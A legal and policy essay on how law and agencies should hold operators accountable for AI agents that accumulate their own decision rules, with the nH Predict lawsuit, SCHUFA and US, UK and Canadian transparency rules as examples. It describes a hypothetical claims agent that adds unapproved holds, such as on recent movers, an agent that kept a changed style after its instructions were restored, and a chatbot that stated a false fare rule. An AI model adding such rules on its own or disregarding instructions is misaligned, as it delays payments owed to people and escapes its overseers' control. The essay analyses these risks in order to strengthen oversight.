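The case for treating a company like a government is stronger where people need its service and can't easily get it elsewhere. Lawmakers have already regulated private decisions in several such fields, and in one of them insurers must publish their criteria. Size alone is a poor reason for treating a company this way, since a supermarket's prices also affect millions of people.

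### Published criteria in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, private companies provide this insurance in return for public money. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth puts Medicare Advantage membership at 30.8 million, just over half of those eligible.

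These insurers must follow Medicare's coverage rules. Since 2024, a federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(b)(6), has let them write their own "internal coverage criteria" where those rules are incomplete. The criteria must be based on current evidence from widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. The insurer must publish them, along with a summary of the evidence, a list of sources and the reasons for adopting them. This is close to what a government agency publishes with a final rule, except that the insurer doesn't have to invite public comments first.

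The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, applied this to software in a memo to insurers in February 2024. An algorithm may not apply internal criteria that the insurer hasn't published. Because published criteria are fixed, an insurer may not use AI to change them over time either. If an AI agent began refusing nursing-home care to anyone with a relative living nearby, the insurer would be breaking the rules, even if nobody there knew.

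What an insurer must publish depends on what counts as a criterion, and an insurer can say that its software only helps staff plan a patient's discharge. In late 2024 CMS proposed a definition covering tools an insurer relies on to judge whether care is necessary, including tools made by other companies, but it left the definition out of its April 2025 final rule. An insurer can also publish only the criteria it knows about, so someone would have to compare those criteria with its decisions to find a rule that had accumulated unnoticed.

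### The nH Predict lawsuit

In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. By Potter's account, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth over naviHealth's nH Predict software. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients, and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

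The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth gave staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others. If staff rarely departed from the predictions under such a target, that would show they were obeying their managers, not that the predictions were accurate.

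UnitedHealth disputes this. In the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool is a guide for telling families and carers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. No court has yet decided who is right.

The complaint's best-known claim is that the software has a 90% error rate. This figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and it may overstate the error rate across all denials because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its source is a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Potter reports that about 12% of refusals of advance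 approval in Medicare Advantage are appealed, which still leaves most refusals unexamined, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeed.

Judge Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject. The other two claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, rest on documents in which UnitedHealth told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. If software made the decisions, UnitedHealth broke that promise. Tunheim also excused the patients from completing Medicare's appeals process. They alleged that UnitedHealth denied coverage again after successful appeals and paid the few patients who neared the end of the process, so that no case could reach a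 judge.

The lawsuit is therefore about who made the decisions. The court doesn't have to consider whether the predictions were a sound basis for ending care, or whether the company should have published them. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, on the pay and discipline of care coordinators, and on oversight by its AI Review Board. It did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which the magistrate judge found irrelevant to a claim about a contract. The patients could win without seeing the rule, and UnitedHealth could prevent similar claims by rewriting one sentence in next year's documents.

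The same order cites a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone doesn't separate the software's effect from that of any other changes the company made at the time.

In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients also argue that members overpaid, because their premiums were meant to buy a review process they didn't get. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess a price a regulator has approved. The court let it add that defence on 1 September, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no ruling on whether the patients may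 sue on behalf of all affected members.

### When a score is itself a decision

European law has dealt with the defence that software only advises. SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

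Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the credit bureau SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision when it calculated a loan applicant's score. This would have left the applicant without a proper explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person normally has a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

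Like the D.C. Circuit in the groundwater case, the Court looked at how people use a tool instead of what its owner calls it. But it placed responsibility on whoever produced the score. If five insurers closely follow the scores of one company's AI agent, that company may be making an automated decision about each of their customers.

The Court set no figure for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, which suggests measuring how often the lender follows the score when it is poor. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with poor scores and, for other reasons, 200 of 900 with good scores. Only 2% of applicants with poor scores get a loan, yet the bank's decisions match the scores in about 80% of all cases, which may look like independent judgment.

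The ruling concerned two separate organisations. It is less clear that it applies when one insurer's agent calculates a score and the insurer's own staff approve the hold, because the insurer has all the information needed to explain the decision. The rights also concern one person's result, but a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), makes them more useful for finding a rule. The Court held that a company must explain in intelligible terms the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that it might do this by showing how different data would have changed the result. A customer who learned that the agent would have paid her if she hadn't moved would discover the address rule, but she still couldn't make the insurer drop it.

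### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The California privacy regulator's own rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties.

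| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Output that is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Software that replaces human decision-making, or nearly does |
| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, public benefits | Education, jobs, housing, lending, health care |
| What the person learns | That software is in use; within 30 days of an adverse outcome, what part it played | That software is in use; on request, its logic and its output in their case |
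| What the person can ask for | Correction of wrong data; human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | To opt out, unless the firm offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
| What the firm must keep | Records showing compliance, for three years | A risk assessment that covers the software's logic |

Both laws are mainly about individual decisions. In Colorado, the person who reviews a decision must have authority to override it, must look at the underlying evidence and must not default to the software's output. The law doesn't require anyone to have the power to change the rule, so a reviewer could release one customer's payment while the agent holds the next customer's for the same reason. However, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. To provide that information, a firm would have to find out that its agent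 treats a change of address as a factor. This may be the law's most useful effect on accumulated rules.

Colorado also requires software suppliers to tell their business customers about updates likely to affect the software's results, including changes to model parameters and default settings. This duty is a poor fit for rules that an agent accumulates through its own notes, because when the agent writes a note while working for the insurer, the supplier has issued no update and may not know about the note. The insurer's records may include version numbers and change logs, but it doesn't have to publish any threshold.

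California's risk assessment comes closer to examining the rule itself. The firm must describe the software's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, record who approved the assessment, and update it within 45 days of a material change. A new rule that delays hundreds of honest customers ought to count as a material change, but the firm can update the assessment only if it notices the rule. Customers cannot demand to see the assessment, although the regulator can.

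Colorado's law does not cover activities "relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", which probably exempts the insurer's 0.30 cut-off and could exempt the state agency's too. It largely exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, including health insurers, so it would do little for a patient like Lokken. It also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms in insurance. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The attorney general must invite written comments and hold a public hearing before making rules about what counts as influencing a decision, but a company can choose a threshold that influences decisions without doing either.

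### What a principal answers for

Private law has long dealt with people who make rules while working for someone else. The common law of principal and agent applies when one person, the principal, has another act on their behalf and under their control. Lawyers call the second person an agent, but "representative" is clearer here because the law developed for people, not software. Kolt uses this law to analyse AI agents, with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves unclear whether the agent may use any platform and when it should ask for consent. An instruction to "hold claims that look suspicious" leaves similar gaps.

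A human representative generally has authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, including whatever the job requires. If an insurer tells a claims manager to hold suspicious claims and she sets the threshold at 0.30, she is using the discretion it gave her. The insurer is responsible for the resulting holds as if its directors had chosen the number. It can't defend itself by saying they didn't know, because the law usually treats a principal as knowing what a representative knows about matters within her job. The insurer's obligations to the customer depend on the contract. If the policy promises to pay valid claims within 14 days, holding a valid claim for eight weeks is a breach, whatever rule caused the hold. But the insurer doesn't have to explain the rule to the customer.

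Agency law doesn't fit AI agents exactly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, defines the agency relationship by mutual consent, and a program can't legally consent. A comment in the *Restatement* treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. This makes it harder for an operator to escape responsibility, because the operator can't argue that its own instrument exceeded the authority it was given.

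A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded him about C$650 in damages. His claim was relatively easy to prove because the chatbot had put the false rule in writing, whereas customers have no such evidence when an agent applies a cut-off without telling them.

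Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling representatives will work on AI agents, which can make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. An insurer can withhold a claims manager's bonus but has no real equivalent for software, so any legal pressure has to fall on the operator.

Tolerance matters most when a representative goes beyond her authority. Suppose the insurer had told the claims manager to ignore changes of address, and she counted them anyway. The insurer can still ratify what she did, meaning adopt it, either expressly or by conduct that implies consent, such as knowingly keeping the benefit. Silence may be enough if an insurer that disagreed would have been expected to object.

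Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, much as a city is responsible for a custom that its policymakers knew about. A director who reads an analysis showing that the company holds nearly every recent mover's claim, and leaves the address rule in place for another quarter, has probably ratified it, but a director who sees only that holds rose by 12% last quarter has not. Ratification is also possible without this knowledge if a principal knows that it lacks information and goes ahead anyway, since a court may find that it accepted the risk. That could apply to an insurer that keeps the savings from its agent's holds but chooses not to ask how the agent selects them.

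Ratification also gives the earlier act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start. An insurer that ratifies the address rule in April is therefore responsible for the holds in January as well. In public law, by contrast, tolerating a rule does not justify the earlier holds. A private customer's lawyer could therefore achieve a good deal by sending the insurer's board a chart of its holds, but she would need data on many claims to draw one, and her client has data only on her own claims.

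## Review, notice and contestability

A chart of past holds can prove that a rule exists, but it doesn't release the held payments. Once an operator knows about an accumulated rule, it can have an official review the rule, tell people about it, or let them challenge it. Review catches rules that nobody with authority chose. Notice lets people prepare for a rule or object to it. Contestability catches rules that seem sensible to officials but work badly for claimants they didn't have in mind. Doing one well doesn't make up for leaving out another. The state agency could review its address rule carefully every month and still never tell claimants about it.

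### Review by an official who can change the rule

In the claims office, an engineer would first list the AI agent's rules by reading its notes and rerunning past claims to find patterns that no note explains. She would also count how many claims each rule changed in the past month. An official with authority over benefits policy would then adopt, amend or delete each rule. To adopt a rule, the official would have to write down a reason for it, so the 0.30 cut-off would have an author and a justification. The engineer would rerun the claims to check that the changes had worked, since the agent in Tallam's test kept most of its new style after its old instructions were restored. Finally, the agency would release any claims still held under a deleted rule, because deleting a note changes only how the agent treats later claims.

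Who approves a rule matters because an engineer has no authority to decide how long claimants should wait. Canada's federal government gives a similar job to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another named senior official. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that the directive now requires this official to approve a system's impact assessment as well as complete and publish it.

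The agency also has to decide what happens to rules the official hasn't yet reviewed. If a note stays in force until somebody deletes it, it lasts longer whenever the official is too busy to review it. The agency could instead make each rule expire after 30 days unless the official adopts it, though a note about a real fraud ring might then lapse while the official is on holiday.

Review takes staff time, and its main weakness is that everyone involved works for the operator. If the agency judges the official's unit by how much fraud it catches, she may adopt the address rule in good faith, and no one involved is required to point out that people who lose their income often move.

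### What the log has to contain

The official can only review what the agency has recorded. For the address rule, a useful log would contain five entries.

| Entry | Example | What the official can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Hold if the address changed in the past 30 days" | What the agent does now |
| Its origin | One copy of the agent wrote it on 3 March, after a run of frauds from rented addresses in one county | Whether the evidence covers the rest of the state |
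| Its version | Third; the first had an exception for people who moved in with family | Whether a rewrite lost something |
| Cases affected | 180 claims last month that the agent would otherwise have paid | How much the rule matters |
| Departures | Who argued against the rule, who succeeded and why, with corrections of fact listed separately | Whether the rule is open to argument |

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that accompanies an agent and sets out what it may and may not do. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on and a condition, and it either allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry period. The file also lists its owner, version number, review dates and who must sign off changes. An auditor can compare two versions line by line to see what changed.

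A Policy Card would have helped with the contractor who lowered the cut-off to 0.10, because the change would have needed a signature. It helps less with rules the agent develops itself. The format assumes that people write the rules, so none of its main sections covers how an agent arrived at one. Mavračić also provides a program that checks each card for errors, such as an expiry date before the start date, or logs kept for less time than the interval between reviews. A card could pass all these checks while the agent held recent movers for a reason that isn't on the card.

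Kaptein and colleagues propose enforcing such policies with a program outside the agent. They argue that instructions only make a violation less likely, because an agent can ignore them. The program would consider each proposed action and the steps leading up to it before the agent could act. In the claims office, it could block any hold that didn't cite an adopted rule, such as one that openly relied on the address note. It would miss a hold where the change of address had tipped the decision but the agent cited an adopted rule about gaps in pay records.

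Logs miss the most when the rule is in the model's weights, because there is no written rule to copy into the file. The agency can still record the claim, the decision, the reason the agent gave and the version of the model. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo suggests running a constant set of test cases before and after retraining and comparing the activity inside the network. A difference could warn the agency that the model's reasoning had changed even if the overall hold rate hadn't, but the agency still wouldn't have the new rule in words. Test cases also reveal only the effects of the factors they vary, so the agency has to keep old models and full claim files to test for a rule that someone suspects later. Keeping them adds storage costs and privacy risks.

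### Letters, registers and public comment

The simplest notice is a sentence in the letter to the claimant, such as "We held your payment because you changed address in the past 30 days." Adding it takes almost no effort once the agency knows the rule. But the letter arrives after the hold has begun, and it doesn't reach legal-aid offices or researchers who might see a problem with the rule as a whole.

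The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is a template for a public register in which public bodies describe the software they use in decisions that affect people. Each record names the accountable team and senior official, and explains how staff use the output, how many decisions it affects and how people can appeal. Most teams take three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. For a rule that built up gradually from an agent's thresholds, gathering that information would take longer than writing the record.

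The claims agent would need a transparency record if it belonged to a UK department. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence a decision affecting the public, including those that only score or sort cases. However, the standard's field for logic, rules and criteria is optional, so a department could fill in every compulsory field without mentioning the 0.30 cut-off.

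UK departments had published 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. They also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and the 125 records cannot be converted into a compliance rate. No single mandatory mechanism counts all the AI tools in use, the minister Ian Murray said in a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

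Murray also explained that the standard is government policy, not law. The government enforces it through processes such as spending controls, under which a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. This works when a department buys software, but an agent that writes itself a new rule doesn't request funding, so spending controls don't apply to the rule.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they put a system into use, and to give people notice before it decides their cases. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so having a caseworker approve each decision doesn't exempt a system. A significant modification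 requires a new assessment, but an accumulated rule could fail to trigger one because no person modified anything. The directive also requires scheduled updates, which might reveal the rule if the department checks decisions as well as documents.

In November 2025 Canada introduced a public register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, though some of the others may have no AI to list. About 39% of the systems were in production, and 86% were for internal use. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how staff learn to interpret its output or when they should overrule it. One entry, on automated identity checks, used the blanket phrase "when certain criteria are met". The paper concludes that such registers can offer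 "visibility without contestability". It examined the entries and not the systems, so some departments may have better safeguards than their entries describe.

Australia has required AI transparency statements from federal agencies since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, reported in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that many departments and agencies had not made theirs easy to find or informative.

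In all three countries, disclosure is usually by tool or by organisation. A claimant could learn that the agency uses an AI agent to detect fraud without learning that the agent holds the claims of people who have just moved. Caputo's proposal comes closer to disclosing rules. An agency would keep a file on each AI system, including a log of changes, and would have to publish notice of any *material* change and explain its expected effects. A change could be material if it altered the rate of approvals, the factors that drive decisions or the effect on a particular group. This would cover the address rule wherever the agent stored it, provided the agency looked for changes by comparing the agent's decisions over time instead of waiting for someone to install an update.

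Full notice and comment adds a duty to answer significant objections. It takes far more work than any other kind of notice, which is a reason to save it for rules that affect many people and leave them little room to argue.

### Whether publication helps fraudsters

The usual objection to publishing a fraud rule is that fraudsters will use it to avoid detection. Someone who knows about the address rule can claim from an old address. The UK government acknowledges this risk, but advises departments to give less detail in most cases rather than withhold the record. For example, a department can describe the type of data a tool uses without naming each source.

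The risk of publishing a rule depends on how well the rule identifies fraud. Suppose the address rule holds 180 claims a month that the agent would otherwise pay, of which 9 (5%) are fraudulent and 171 are honest. In the worst case, all 9 fraudsters read the published rule and avoid it. If half the honest claimants also read it and send a copy of their lease with the claim, about 85 people receive their money on time. The 0.30 cut-off implies that a wrongful hold is 0.43 times as bad as a missed fraud, so sparing 85 people outweighs about 37 missed frauds. Publication would add at most 9, so it is clearly worthwhile by the agency's own weighting.

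If 60% of the 180 claims were fraudulent, publishing the rule would mean missing 108 frauds to spare 36 honest people, a benefit worth only about 15 missed frauds. On these assumptions, the agency should publish a rule when fewer than about 18% of the claims it catches are fraudulent. The objection to publishing is therefore much stronger for accurate rules than for crude ones, and an agency that has never reviewed a rule doesn't know how accurate it is.

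Publishing a numerical cut-off such as 0.30 is riskier if claimants can see their scores, because a fraud ring could file many claims and learn how to stay below it. If the scores stay internal, the cut-off is of little use to a fraudster who can't calculate a score. Commenters can still use it to work out how the agency weighs leaving a claimant without rent money for a month against missing a fraud. The agency could publish the cut-off and disclose the scoring formula only to auditors and judges.

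### Challenging the facts, the application or the rule

A claimant whose payment is on hold can make three kinds of argument. She can dispute the facts, for example by showing that she never moved and the software confused her with someone else. She can accept the facts but dispute how the agency applied the rule, for example because she moved in with her sister and the rule once had an exception for family. Or she can dispute the rule itself, with evidence that people who have just moved commit no more fraud than anyone else.

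Ordinary appeals handle the argument that a score is wrong well, and the argument that the cut-off is wrong badly. Suppose the software holds payments that score 0.30 or higher, and 100 people appeal. The appeals officer recalculates each score and applies the same cut-off. In 35 cases the software had used wrong information and the correct score is below 0.30, so the officer releases the payment. The other 65 scores are correct, so those appeals fail. The agency can report that 35% of appeals succeed, which looks like evidence that it is open to challenge, although no objection to the cut-off could have succeeded.

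The UK government illustrates its standard with a fictional council that uses software to allocate school places. Parents can appeal to a human officer, but are likely to succeed only if the council has applied its admissions criteria incorrectly. This limit is reasonable in the example because the council publishes its criteria and consulted schools and parent groups when it chose among options. Nobody is consulted about an accumulated rule beforehand, so if appeals were limited in the same way, people would have no chance to contest the rule at any stage. The fictional council also feeds officers' overrides and the results of appeals back into the software, which is one way an agent can pick up new rules.

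Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to any regulation of whole systems. They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or broader standards, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also substantive protections. The second distinction explains why the appeals failed. A right to human review of the claim within 14 days is purely procedural, so the agency can honour it with an officer who applies the same cut-off. A right to payment unless the agency has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud gives the officer a standard for judging whether 0.30 is too low.

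ACUS Recommendation 2017-5, on policy statements, addresses challenges to the rule itself. It advises agencies to give the public a fair opportunity to argue for a different lawful approach, or for changing or withdrawing the policy. An agency may still order junior staff to follow the policy strictly if the public keeps that opportunity, for example because higher officials can authorise a different approach. The recommendation also suggests sending an appeal against a refusal to a higher official who isn't the direct superior of whoever refused. It is advice and gives claimants no enforceable right. It also assumes a written policy, so the state agency would have to write down the address rule before anyone could argue for a different one.

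At the claims office, a fair opportunity would begin with a letter that names the rule and the official responsible for it. The claimant, or a legal-aid office on her behalf, would send an argument against the rule, and the official would answer in writing. If the official changed the rule, the agency would release every claim it was holding on the same ground, including those of people who never complained. This process catches mistakes that internal review misses. Reasoned answers take time to write, but once the official has answered an argument, she can refer to that answer until someone raises something new.

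### A graded scheme for the claims office

An operator can't apply every safeguard to every rule, so it needs a way to choose. The scheme and figures here are invented for illustration, and an operator would have to set its own limits. The state agency decides 4,000 claims a month and has named its rules in letters to claimants for six months, so people have had a chance to argue against them.

The first test is whether the rule affects outsiders. If it doesn't change what claimants receive, when they receive it or what they must do, the agency logs it and checks it occasionally. If it does change any of these, an official reviews the rule, the letter names it, and claimants can contest it. The second test is the number of cases. A rule that changes more than 1% of claims, or 40 a month, also goes into a public register with the reasons for it. The third is how often people who accepted the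 facts and argued against the rule were granted a departure from it. If the agency can be fairly sure that this rate is below 5%, it must put the rule through notice and comment or open it to real argument.

| Rule | Effect on claimants | Claims changed per month | Successful arguments in six months | What applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put employment dates first in the summary of each file | None | 0 | | Log and occasional check |
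| Ask for a second proof of identity after a change of name | Two-week delay | 12 (0.3%) | 1 of 4 | Review, letter and chance to contest |
| Hold the claims of recent movers | Eight weeks without payment | 180 (4.5%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | The same, plus the public register |
| Hold claims that score above 0.30 | Eight weeks without payment | 500 (12.5%) | 0 of 60 | The same, plus notice and comment unless the agency opens the cut-off to argument |

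Zero successes in 60 attempts is just enough evidence to apply the third test to the cut-off, since the highest true success rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 4.9%. Ten attempts would be too few for the agency to draw a conclusion. If nobody has argued against a rule, the agency should not assume that everyone is content. It could ask a legal-aid office to submit some test arguments and see how officials respond.

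The agency could avoid notice and comment on the cut-off by letting officials consider whether 0.30 is too low. It could also keep paying while a caseworker checks the file, which would remove most of the harm and change the answer to the first test. The address rule doesn't need notice and comment because 30% of the arguments against it succeeded. But a success rate that high suggests the rule needs an exception, and the official should add one so that people don't have to argue for it case by case.

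Canada's directive already uses a graded scheme. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a score places each project at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards. Adding safeguards doesn't lower the level. In the illustration, by contrast, a higher departure rate reduces the procedure a rule needs, because American courts treat openness to argument as a mark of guidance. That gives officials a reason to grant a few easy exceptions to stay above 5%, so someone outside the claims office would have to read the reasons for the exceptions as well as count them.

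The second test has no basis in law. A legislative rule that affects 12 people needs the same public procedure as one that affects 500, so the state's procedure act would override the scheme wherever the act applied. Counting cases only helps an operator decide how much effort to make beyond what the law requires. The agency would need to count cases within small groups as well as overall.

### Delay, staff and rigid rules

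Caputo gives a strong reason to be wary of more procedure. The latest revision of the federal air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires a concise statement. Caputo argues that each procedural requirement makes sense alone, but together they make government slower and harder to understand. Agencies write to survive lawsuits rather than to inform the public, and companies that can afford to sue get more attention than the people a rule is meant to protect.

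Delay is a good argument against requiring notice and comment for every threshold, since a fraud ring could empty a benefits fund while the agency answered comments on how to detect it. It is a much weaker argument against review, because an official who has never heard of the 0.30 cut-off can't improve it, and an agent that learns mostly from its own holds may not improve it either. The agency can also avoid much of the delay by letting a new rule operate for 30 days before review, as long as the letters name the rule from the first day, or by approving in advance the limits within which the agent may adjust a setting.

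Caputo's alternative also adds some procedure, since the proposed file covers about ten subjects, from data sources to the vendor's contract. Caputo would require less for low-stakes systems, and would have judges check that an agency had audited its software properly instead of relying on the agency's expertise. One audit could then support thousands of decisions. But an audit can show that a cut-off of 0.30 works as the agency describes without settling whether 0.30 is fair to claimants.

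Another objection is that nobody is available to do the reviewing. Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security official at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a person involved in AI tasks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas would give agents minimal privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans involved. Both were speaking about AI and security in general, not about benefit decisions.

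Rojas has a point about checking every case. In the illustration, the cut-off and the address rule together produce 680 holds a month. Checking them all at half an hour each would take 340 hours, and tired caseworkers might approve most of them anyway. Reviewing rules takes less time. If the agent develops 20 new rules a month that affect claimants, and each takes two hours to test and read, the official and the engineer need 40 hours. The 154 arguments against rules over six months come to about 26 a month, which would take 78 hours at three hours each. The total is 118 hours, about a third of the time needed to check every hold. The agency would still have to correct factual mistakes, as any benefits office does.

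Kaptein and colleagues likewise consider human approval useful only when a policy determines when to ask for it and what the reviewer sees. An agency that can't spare even 118 hours could limit how many rules the agent develops by switching off its memory or restricting the grounds on which it may hold a claim. The agency would lose some of the benefit of an agent that learns, but a staff shortage is a poor reason to let software make more policy than anyone has time to read.

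The last objection is that turning a habit into a formal rule can make things worse for claimants. Under *Pacific Gas*, the woman with a score of 0.31 can argue that the 0.30 cut-off is too low if it is only a policy statement, but she generally can't once the agency has adopted it through notice and comment. The cut-off also becomes harder to correct, because the agency has to repeat the procedure to change it.

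Flexibility mostly helps people who know they can ask for an exception and have the time to argue for one. A claimant about to lose her flat may be better off with a firm rule that the agency must pay her within two weeks than with a right to debate the threshold. The agency can also write flexibility into a formal rule, as the Social Security Administration did with its disability grid. A formal cut-off could let caseworkers release a payment when the claimant had a good explanation, and could expire after two years unless the agency renewed it with evidence of how many honest claimants' payments it had delayed.
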